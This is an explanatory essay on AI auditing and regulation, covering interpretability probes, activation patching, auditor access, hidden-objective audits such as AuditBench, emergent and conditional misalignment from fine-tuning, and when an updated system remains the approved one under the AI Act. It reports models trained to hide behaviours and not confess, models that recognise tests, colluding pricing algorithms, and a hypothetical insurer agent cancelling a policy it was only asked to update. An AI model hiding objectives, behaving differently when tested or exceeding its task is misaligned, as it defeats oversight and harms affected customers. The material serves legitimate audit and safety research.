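When a CV tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the cause lies somewhere in the calculation that turns the CV into a ranking. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every step of that calculation, but the record is a vast quantity of numbers. *Interpretability* research tries to work out what those numbers mean. Under DO-178C, engineers write down what each part of the software should do before they write the code. Interpretability researchers try to recover a similar map after training.

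They mostly study *activations*, the results each layer of a network calculates for a particular input. Unlike the parameters, activations change from one CV to the next.

### Linear probes

The simplest method is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations that works much like the credit score formula. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* uses a toy model with three neurons. A researcher feeds it texts about cats and finds average activations of (0.8, 0, 0.35). To check a new text, the researcher can multiply each of its activations by the matching average and add the results. Activations of (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) give 0.48 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.62, which suggests the text is about cats, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) gives only 0.08.

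An inspector of the CV tool could record activations at one layer for 1,000 older and 1,000 younger applicants, fit a weighted sum of those activations on half of the applicants, and test whether it separates older from younger applicants in the other half. If it does, information about age is present at that layer, but the ranking may not depend on it.

A failed probe can also be informative. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's internal representations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against pandering than a list of harmless answers. The auditor would have to try nonlinear probes too, because a linear probe only computes a weighted sum and can miss information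 stored in a more complicated form.

The most impressive probe results concern deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose probes separated honest from strategically deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones.

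If 1 answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would flag at least 95 of those and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged answers would be deceptive. That is good enough to choose which answers a person should read, but not to accuse a provider. The researchers also needed scenarios in which they knew which answers were deceptive, and an inspector looking for an unknown objective has no such examples.

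### Activation patching

*Activation patching* tests whether a signal affects the output. The inspector runs the tool on two copies of a CV, one with the graduation year 1985 and the other with 2015, and saves the activations from both. Then the inspector runs the 1985 copy again, but at one chosen place swaps in the activations from the 2015 copy. A common measure of the effect is

recovery = (patched score − 1985 score) ÷ (2015 score − 1985 score)

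If the copies score 60 and 70, and the patched run scores 68, the recovery is 0.8. Most of the effect of the graduation year can therefore pass through that place. This result is closer to a link in a functional map than a probe's result is, because it shows that a part of the model affects the score.

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) shows that a link between a function and a place inside a model can be fragile. Yoo patched a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, as it answered forced-choice questions about policy texts. Some questions asked about the force of a rule, such as whether it is an obligation, and others asked who has authority. On the questions about force, patching the end of the prompt recovered about 20% of the correct answer's lead at layer 7 and 14% at layer 8, above the threshold of about 9%. No place in the model passed the threshold on the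 questions about authority. When Yoo changed the prompt around the questions, nothing passed on the questions about force either. The maker of a CV tool can change its prompt in minutes, and would have to repeat the patching after each change to know whether the result still held.

### Sparse autoencoders and the search for a complete map

Probes and patching test only for things somebody thought to look for. In aviation, coverage measurement exposed a maintenance switch that nobody had thought to look for. To get the same benefit with a model, an inspector would need an inventory of everything the model does. Single neurons seemed a poor basis for that inventory, because a network can represent concepts with combinations of neurons. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean a cat, 1 and 3 a chair, and 2 and 3 bread.

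A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to untangle the combinations. It rewrites each set of activations as a mixture of *features* from a much longer list and then rebuilds the original activations from the mixture. Training typically minimises

(original − rebuilt activations)² + λ × total strength of the features used

The first term penalises lost information, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. People, or another model, then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. If a feature labelled "trade union" was active on some CVs, an inspector could patch it to see whether the feature lowered their ranking, even though the prompt doesn't mention unions.

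According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model got different maps. A feature that researchers labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. When researchers used the maps for practical tasks such as lie detection, simpler methods generally worked as well. Seth and Sankarapu list several papers with similar findings, including some in which sparse autoencoders performed worse than linear probes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific problems.

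Better tools might still not produce a single map. Suppose two parts of the CV tool each carry a copy of the applicant's age, and either copy is enough to lower the ranking. One researcher can disable the second copy and show that the first explains the behaviour, and another can do the reverse. Both have found a real circuit, but a provider could honestly report one and remove it, and the tool would still mark down older applicants because the other copy remains. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, cites evidence that methods for explaining individual decisions can also contradict each other about which inputs mattered for the same output.

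Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *I Can See Everything* arguing that researchers gave up on single neurons too early. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output) have one main job, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. thezvi considers the work important but the excitement overdone, partly because the 90% isn't directly comparable with earlier, much lower estimates. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it, so a lot of money may depend on the claim. Even if the claim holds up, a list of what each neuron responds to is more like a parts list than a functional map, because an inspector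 would still have to find out which neurons combine to reject an applicant.

Anthropic's team has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and now concentrates on work likely to affect safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons have as much to do with the demand for such work as with the difficulty of full understanding. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from outside, and the company has more misbehaviour to explain after recent incidents. Still, a legislator shouldn't write a rule that depends on a complete map when the two companies' teams have moved away from making one their main goal. OpenAI's published methods don't depend on one either. *How we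 measure alignment* describes fixed tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour, all of which measure what a model does.

### What an auditor is allowed to see

Most auditors couldn't use these methods anyway, because they can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What becomes possible |
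|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, attempts to provoke failures by hand |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis, but not to copy the parameters | Probes, patching, further training |
| White-box | The full model | The same analyses, on a copy the auditor can hold |
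| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, internal test results | Tracing a problem to the data or to a decision |

Providers often object that auditors could leak their models. De facto white-box access largely addresses this concern because the parameters can stay on the provider's servers. However, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make such access both flexible and secure. Auditors can also use this access to train the model a little further and see whether a dangerous ability comes back.

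*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. Black-box tests work on any kind of model and, unlike a description of its training, provide concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. According to the paper, the results also reflect how the system would behave in practice. That isn't true of a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, which is one reason to ask for more than black-box access.

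### Finding a planted fault

Researchers can measure how much extra access helps by hiding a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025. Seth and Sankarapu report that the teams with interpretability tools did much better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the data. But that team lacked both the tools and the data, and either could explain its result. The other teams also had far better access than outside auditors usually get.

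In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% by using another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, without looking inside the target.

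The internal tools did worse. They raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but sparse autoencoders helped little on any group. One method that added an "honesty" direction to the activations reduced the overall rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful clues that the agent ignored, mistook for noise or failed to turn into a guess, so a more capable auditor might get more out of them.

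These figures also imply that a clean audit is weak evidence that a model is clean. If an auditor finds 58% of hidden behaviours and never accuses a clean model, it still misses 42% of them. By the earlier odds formula, finding nothing then raises the odds that a model is clean from 1:1 to about 2.4:1, or from 50% to roughly 70%. A real auditor would also accuse some clean models, but Sheshadri and colleagues couldn't measure how often because all their models had hidden behaviours.

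*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that has done better. It consists of one model trained to describe an activation in words and a second trained to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. On an automated auditing benchmark, agents with the tool outperformed the alternatives and could succeed without seeing the training data.

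Training rewards a description for being useful to the second model, whether or not it is true, so a fluent description can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. An inspector who receives such descriptions in a technical file should expect similar checks.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu start from what laws require. They call a safety claim *fragile*, even if it may be true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions or when the evidence doesn't support the claim. "Our CV tool has no hidden preferences" claims that something is absent, so it stays fragile even after 10,000 tests find no such preferences.

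The *audit gap* is the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a law accepts and the access that independent verifiers can get. Seth and Sankarapu coded 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks for this gap. They defined verifiers' access as the highest level routinely available in 2024 and 2025 to four evaluation bodies: the British government's AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. They rated an instrument green if that level is enough, amber if a special access arrangement could close the gap, and red if verifiers don't yet have the necessary access at scale.

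Sixteen of the 21 entries were rated amber. Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme was partly green, because it mostly makes claims that ordinary tests can check. A United Nations resolution received no colour. The inventory shows three red entries (four in the text): the AI Act's articles on human oversight, provider duties and conformity assessment, California's Senate Bill 53, and the vetoed bill that preceded it. The AI Act, for example, requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. A provider could therefore comply by highlighting a few words in a CV, without showing why the tool rejected the applicant.

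Seth and Sankarapu admit that the coding is partly a judgement about what verifiers ought to be able to obtain. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text and have no data over time to show that the gap is widening. They also accept that some laws were deliberately written to require a careful process rather than proof of a result.

That last concession weakens the case for the red coding more than they acknowledge. California's law and the AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models are both coded as giving access to behaviour and documents, yet one is red and the other amber. The difference comes from what they take the Californian law to imply, including that a model has no hidden objectives. But the requirement they cite is for a report on how the developer assessed catastrophic risk, which a developer can write without proving that the model has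 no hidden objectives.

Their scale is also less precise than it looks. It ranks access on a single ladder, with documents one step above behaviour and access by state authorities at the top. Casper and colleagues treat documents as a separate kind of access, since an auditor can have all of a model's documents and none of its activations, or the reverse. The evidence about access is also becoming outdated. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Goodfire's researchers analyse its models' internals. The inventory is more useful as a set of questions to ask about each law than as a measurement.

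### A pilot with thresholds

Seth and Sankarapu don't want legislators to require internal evidence yet. They propose a voluntary trial with six rules:

1. The provider makes a claim that a test can decide, for example that the model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons.
2. It supports the claim with a linear probe that recognises such requests, a patching experiment that identifies the components behind the refusals, and a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training.
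3. An independent party fixes minimum thresholds beforehand. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, disabling the components must shift the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the before-and-after difference must be positive.
4. A verifier reproduces all three results on secure hardware that keeps the parameters sealed.
5. The computing budget is fixed in advance, for instance at one day on a single high-end chip.
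6. The verifier publishes the outcome, including any failure.

They estimate that probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching on models with more than 405 billion is not. The before-and-after comparison also requires access to the model as it was before safety training, which companies may refuse.

The pilot's first rule excludes the claim that motivates the paper, "This model has no hidden objective", unless somebody can turn it into something a test can decide. The rule allows a bounded claim about how reliably a model refuses, but ordinary tests can already partly support that claim. The 0.95 threshold comes from probes for deception, and nobody has shown that it's the right level for refusals.

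The trial could still add something to ordinary tests. The imaginary toy that refused any request containing the word "help" passed its six test questions. Patching could have shown that its refusals depended on that word, not on whether the request was dangerous. Stanovsky and colleagues say that interpretability falls well short of the guarantees regulators need, and this result wouldn't provide one. But it would supply a small part of the causal theory they consider missing, because the inspector could predict how the toy would answer untested questions.

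Seth and Sankarapu name three findings that would change their view within two or three years. The first is that ordinary evaluations routinely catch hidden objectives before release. The second is that probes, patching and before-and-after comparisons are no better than good behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. The third is that oversight bodies accept evidence about a developer's process as sufficient proof of absence claims. AuditBench already provides some evidence for the second, because a tool that only wrote prompts beat every tool that used the model's internals, but natural language autoencoders provide evidence against it.

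### Another document for the file

A provider could attach a probe score and a diagram of features to its technical file as easily as a policy document, and few inspectors would know how to interpret them. Seth and Sankarapu consider a version of this objection the strongest one to their proposal. An experiment by Yoo suggests that the danger is real. A language model wrote audit reports on 60 policy passages, using different packages of evidence. Some packages contained internal evidence from a second model that had processed the same passage, while in others Yoo replaced this with internal evidence from a different passage.

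The auditor cited about 10.1 items per report when given the right internal evidence, 9.7 when given the wrong evidence, and 3.9 when given only evidence from the text. Human reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports written with the wrong evidence high on both correctness and misuse of evidence. Only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The auditor could get the answer from the passage itself and then add irrelevant citations.

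The auditor was a small model with 7 billion parameters, and the task didn't require internal evidence, so the study can't show how an expert would handle a probe result for a CV tool. It does show that an inspector can't judge internal evidence by how often a report cites it or whether the conclusion sounds right.

Seth and Sankarapu reply that their three kinds of evidence would have to agree, which is harder to fake or to get by luck than any single result. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods fail for different reasons. If each method has a 20% chance of supporting a false claim, and their errors are independent, all three will support it in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. If the same flaw causes all three errors, the figure stays at 20%. In the pilot, the before-and-after comparison tracks the direction that the probe found or the circuit that patching found, so errors in those findings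 would carry over. The verifier also reruns the provider's code. Patching adds the most because it intervenes in the model, but fully independent evidence would need a second team that chose its own examples and methods.

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, warn that explanations can be illusory and need to be validated. A regulator could test them by asking for a planted fault. The maker of the CV tool would train a copy that marks down trade union members, and an outside auditor would examine both versions without knowing which was which. If the auditor found nothing in either, the clean result for the real tool would be almost worthless as evidence.

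## When is an updated system still the system that was approved?

Suppose the maker of a CV-screening tool tests version 1 in January, completes the conformity assessment and releases version 2 in March. The January results are evidence about version 2 only if the two versions are alike in whatever the test measured. A certificate therefore needs a rule for deciding when a changed system still counts as the approved one. If the rule is too strict, correcting a spelling mistake on the login page cancels the certificate, but if it is too loose, the maker can replace the whole model and keep the certificate.

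The problem also arises between copies. When one employer finds that its copy of the tool marks down older applicants, the authority has to decide whether the finding applies to other employers' copies.

Comparing the installed code with the approved code is enough to tell whether the hand-written lift controller is still the system that was approved. Comparing two sets of parameters shows whether a learned model has changed, but not whether the change matters. Retraining can alter every parameter slightly and leave almost every ranking unchanged.

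### The rule on substantial modification

The AI Act draws the line at a *substantial modification*, a change made after the system goes on sale that meets this test:

substantial = not foreseen in the first assessment, and (affects compliance or alters the intended purpose)

A system changed in this way counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. The preamble, quoted in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026), is broader than the definition because it covers any change that *may* affect compliance. The difference matters when nobody has tested the change yet.

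In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) explains that an employer who makes such a change takes over the provider's duties. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, published the paper in a series that Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and other members supported or advised. Schnurr adds that a new assessment may be less work than it sounds. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

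For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical file. Schnurr notes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment. But a provider can plan to retrain a model without knowing how retraining will change it.

A bank could plan for updates to a logistic regression model that predicts loan repayment. If the approved weight on the applicant's credit score is 0.01, the bank could promise to keep it within 10% of that value. An extra 100 points would then multiply the odds of repayment by between e⁰·⁹ and e¹·¹, or about 2.5 to 3.0, for every applicant. An inspector could not use a comparable limit on a language model's parameters to work out how far its answers could change. The model's provider has to set limits on measured results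 instead, and those limits don't cover behavior that no one has measured.

### Sameness by function

Ferrario looks for a criterion in the philosophy of artefacts. Carrara and Vermaas had argued that what makes two artefacts the same is what their designers made them to do, together with the setting in which they have to do it. Ferrario adapts this to AI with three elements:

- the *techno-function*, or core task, such as sorting patients by urgency;
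- the *trustworthiness profile*, a list of the requirements for working properly, such as accuracy, fairness and explanations that people can use;
- the *trustworthiness level*, a combined measure of how well the system meets those requirements at a given time.

Two versions of a system over time, or two copies at a given moment, are the same system if all three match. The Act has a rule for changes over time but, as Ferrario points out, none for comparing two stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, at the same moment. So when a reseller offers a faulty product under another name, an authority has no clear test for whether it is the same system.

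His main example is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After it passes its assessment, an outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients than the training data contained. The provider repeatedly retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds new fairness constraints and a module that explains decisions by describing what would have changed them, for example that a patient ten years older and less severely ill would have received high priority. The hospital's own engineers also make changes that the provider doesn't directly oversee. Clinicians notice that the explanations have become useless for talking to families, and some stop trusting the system, but the provider insists that it is still the same one.

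By Ferrario's criterion, the updated system is not the one that was approved, unless the provider planned for these changes. The fairness constraints and the explanations alter the profile, and he thinks the retraining probably reflects a fall in the level. The profile is the better reason, because he describes accuracy as stable but refers to a drop in his verdict. He also doesn't discuss what the verdict means for the twelve institutions that hold licences. If the engineers changed only one hospital's copy, that copy's test results no longer describe the other eleven.

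The combined level is harder to accept. Ferrario would divide it into broad bands, so that small fluctuations don't count, and would tolerate a temporary fall in one quality if the others stay high. Suppose the CV tool scores 80 for accuracy and 90 for equal treatment of age groups, and an update swaps the two scores. The average is still 85, but older applicants are worse off. Ferrario lets the provider choose the weights as long as it declares and justifies them, so an inspector should ask for the separate scores too.

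The criterion is much less useful when the function is open-ended. Ferrario treats the techno-function as equivalent to the intended purpose, but concedes that equating them requires care with language models. ChatGPT's techno-function is generating text from prompts, but people may use it as a therapist or a reviewer of scientific papers. Every chatbot generates text from prompts, so nearly any replacement would pass that part of the test. The profile can't solve this problem, because what counts as working properly depends on the use.

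Ferrario recommends that providers document and test the roles a system can take on and list the uses they exclude. This covers only the roles that somebody has thought of. The approach works better for a CV tool built on the same language model, because ranking applicants is a definite function and the profile can include a definite requirement, such as how often changing the graduation year may alter the ranking. A regulator can therefore use the criterion to judge whether the CV tool is still the same, but can learn very little from it about the model inside.

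### What the law would notice

A system's behaviour in use can change for at least six reasons, and the rule on substantial modification treats them very differently.

| Source of change | Example for the CV tool | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Monthly refit on the latest applications | Exempt if planned and within the planned limits |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on one employer's staff reviews | Caught if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose |
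| Silent update | The licensed language model changes behind the same name | Caught in principle, if the tool's maker finds out |
| New tools or prompts | The tool starts analysing video interviews | Probably caught; a reworded prompt is a grey area |
| Stored memory | Recruiters' corrections accumulate | Unclear, because there is no single change to assess |
| Changed population | A recession brings in more experienced applicants | Not caught, because the system is the same |

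Schnurr gives an example involving a similar product. A retailer buys a tool approved for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds video analysis. If the first assessment didn't cover these changes, they are likely to count as a substantial modification.

The smaller variants are less clear. The retailer might use the unchanged tool for all its vacancies, or retrain it on the past year's applications, which could shift its accuracy for some groups. The department might also use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off, which could change who gets an interview without altering any code or training data.

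If the language model's supplier replaces it without notice, the CV tool's accuracy may change significantly, and the tool's maker needs to know about the replacement to assess its effect. Schnurr finds that the Act largely does not specify how companies along the supply chain should notify each other of modifications.

The modification rule doesn't cover a change in the population on which a system is used. In Ferrario's hospital example, the outbreak made the training data unrepresentative before anyone changed the software. A provider that left the model alone would have modified nothing, whereas one that retrained it might need a new assessment. The Act does require providers to monitor their systems after sale and check that they still comply, which could reveal the problem. But the modification rule by itself gives a provider some reason to delay a repair.

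A change to one system can also make another perform worse. Schnurr describes a hospital where system A estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and system C uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. A's maker recalibrates A under a plan declared in advance, which makes A more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores C receives no longer mean what they did when C was tested, so C may miss patients who are deteriorating. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

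### Narrow training with wide effects

These rules are harder to apply because a small change to a system can have large effects. Experiments have shown this with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, suggesting that the implied intention behind the examples mattered more than the code.

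Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and training on data other than code can also cause it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect occurs across model families and sizes, but that the harm varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful things.

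The follow-up on personas traced the bad behaviour to a pattern of activations that was already present before fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, and adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised them to as much as 45.4%. Its explanation is that the narrow training mostly strengthens a character the model could already adopt, which would account for how a few thousand examples can have such wide effects. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause as contested, because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data.

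More worrying for a regulator, a retest might not reveal the damage. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in several ways meant to prevent the damage, such as mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and collected 100 answers to each. They repeated the test with a cue that resembled the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

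| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary test | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | near 0% | 0.41% |

In another version, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to the eight ordinary questions. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. By the earlier 3/n rule, 800 answers without a failure would put the failure rate below about 0.4%. That limit would be correct for the eight ordinary questions, but the rate for the fishing question was more than 20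 times higher.

No maker of a CV tool would train it on poisonous recipes, and Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up small-scale and artificial. Fine-tuning isn't harmful in itself, since models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the educational cue. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues, who object that narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and say experimenters should mix in benign examples. The mixtures in the table partly answer this objection, because they greatly reduced misalignment in the ordinary test but did not remove it when a cue was present. *Innocuous-Seeming Data* also reports that harmless material, such as an outdated classification of birds, can unexpectedly change the identity a model adopts.

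These results make it hard to apply the Blue Guide's rule that nobody needs to repeat tests on unaffected aspects. If a mechanic replaces a car's headlights, the old brake tests remain valid, because anyone can see that the parts are separate. But a developer who fine-tunes a language model to read Dutch CVs can't tell without testing whether the change affects how it treats older applicants in English. The sensible course is to rerun all the tests after any change to the parameters, and to add questions that resemble the new training data.

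### Agents that change while they work

An AI agent can change without an update. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act regulates "discrete technical artifacts", but an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, its tools and the permissions people give it. Those risks may grow when an employer connects a recruitment agent to its email system, without a matching increase in legal duties.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's performance requirements too narrow. For systems that learn in use, the robustness requirement deals almost entirely with biased outputs that feed back into later decisions, and largely leaves out agents that adopt new objectives or cause harm through long interactions with others. They give the example of adaptive pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which colluded to raise margins at customers' expense. An inspector who examined only one station's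 algorithm could have missed the collusion.

Nannini and colleagues trace the deepest problem to the product law behind the Act. Under the Blue Guide, a software change is substantial if it alters the product's original functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment didn't anticipate, it creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and someone then makes the modified product available. This test suits a software patch with a release date but is hard to apply to an agent whose behavior changes as it accumulates memory. Those changes have no release date, and it isn't clear that anyone makes the agent available again when the same copy keeps running.

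They call this *runtime behavioural drift*, and note that the draft European standards don't cover memory that builds up between sessions or agents that connect to tools outside their original list. Providers also lack validated methods for measuring drift when several agents work together. However, they conclude only that high-risk agents with *untraceable* drift can't currently comply. A provider can keep dated copies of the agent's memory, rerun a fixed set of CVs every week and restore an earlier copy if the rankings change too much. In its guidance, the Spanish data protection authority similarly asks for separate memories for different users and tasks, strict retention periods and the ability to erase personal data.

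Qin and colleagues offer a different criterion for robots that keep learning. The operator sets a fixed, written commitment that states what the robot is for, what it may do, which skills it has and who may update it. The robot remains the same individual as long as the commitment stands, however much its parameters and memories change. It can learn freely within those limits, but widening them requires the operator's signature. A separate program checks the effect of every action.

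Sameness under this criterion doesn't depend on behaviour, which avoids the problem of drift but is also a weakness. A recruitment agent with permission to rank applicants could begin to rank older people lower without exceeding its authority, and it would still be the approved agent. The change could count under Ferrario's criterion, but only if the profile includes equal treatment. Qin and colleagues disclose that they built the system they use as an example, and they say that its guarantee depends on the checking program being sound.

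### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators can approve some updates in advance. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer tells the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and how they could affect the device's benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For example, the plan for a program that marks fractures might allow retraining on images from a new scanner if the retrained program still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of scans.

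This approach suits planned retraining of a narrow model. It is less useful for a general-purpose model, whose maker would have to say in advance which of its many abilities an update might affect. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that a plan should also require tests of behaviour that nobody intended to change.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that revises itself while handling credit applications. Only the *harness*, the software around the language model, may change, and each revision must pass a gate. The paper relates this to the AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance. According to the paper, the design has no mechanism for monitoring bias and the test data contained no protected characteristics, so a revision that disadvantaged women could pass. American bank regulators offer less guidance on such agents, because their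 April 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

*Dynamic certification* goes further by letting the approval change. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator first approve a system for a narrow use, then widen, restrict or revoke the approval as evidence comes in. A drone might start with daytime flights over the countryside and later receive permission to fly at night or over towns. A delivery robot would go through simulations, then trials in a controlled area with situations designed to make it fail, before reaching ordinary streets.

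The method depends on knowing which uses are close to the approved one. For a drone approved to fly by day, flying at night is a natural next step, but it is hard to say what the next step is for a chatbot that has done well at summarising documents. Updates are also a problem, because if a drone completes 3,000 flights without an accident and its maker then retrains the model, those flights are evidence about the old version. A system that changes every month may never build up much of a record.

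Schnurr more modestly proposes that the European Commission's guidance distinguish changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the human oversight, and give examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial. The guidance could also include numerical thresholds where feasible. Routine updates would normally stay outside the rule. That would suit the companies that support CERRE, but Schnurr also argues, reasonably, that a stricter rule would discourage improvements.

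He adds a safeguard that companies may like less, a periodic review of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Suppose each monthly update lowers the share of older applicants on the shortlist by one percentage point, and the threshold for a new assessment is a two-point drop. No single update reaches the threshold, but after a year the share has fallen by 12 points. The review would catch this only if it compared the current version with the one the provider originally assessed, rather than with last month's.

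### Reviewing what people rely on the system to do

A system can also take on a new role while its software stays the same. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach describes a company that introduces a tool to support decisions, but whose staff come to defer to it until the human sign-off is a formality, even though the approval and audit trail remain in order. Another company adopts a model to summarise documents and ends up using it to rank them. She recommends that boards regularly check whether a system still shapes the same decision, with the same risk, as when they approved it.

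The law is clearer when an employer deliberately turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job candidates than when its staff gradually start using it as one. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which some people in HR begin using to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. No one has decided to change the assistant's purpose, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether the company has become a provider.

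Erpenbach's essay is advice to company boards and contains no data, but growing reliance on a system is easier to measure than most of the changes above. An employer could record how often recruiters depart from the CV tool's ranking. If that fell from 30% of vacancies in the first month to 2% a year later, the tool might have improved, or the recruiters might have stopped checking. The employer could test this by deliberately putting a few CVs in the wrong order and seeing whether the recruiters notice.

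## What records can and cannot reconstruct after an incident

Suppose a health insurer has an AI agent that answers customers' emails and updates their policies. A customer writes, "Please stop taking payments from my old account, I've changed banks." The agent opens her file, where a call-centre worker has noted that she made several expensive claims this year. The agent then cancels her policy and emails a confirmation, which lands in her spam folder. Eight months later, a hospital asks her to pay for an operation herself.

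### Four questions about one cancelled policy

An investigator wants to know what happened, which system version and inputs produced it, whether it would happen again, and why it happened.

| Question | Entries that help | Where the records run out |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The email, the file the agent opened, the cancellation command, the confirmation, and the time of each | The agent acted through a connection that nobody logged |
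| Which version and inputs? | Model version, prompt, tools, stored memory, and a copy of the customer's file as it stood that day | The supplier changed the model behind the same name, or someone has since edited the file |
| Would it happen again? | All of the above, plus the settings that control random choices | The supplier has withdrawn the model, so nobody can run the case again |
| Why did it happen? | The agent's written reasoning, and new runs with altered inputs | The reasoning leaves out what mattered |

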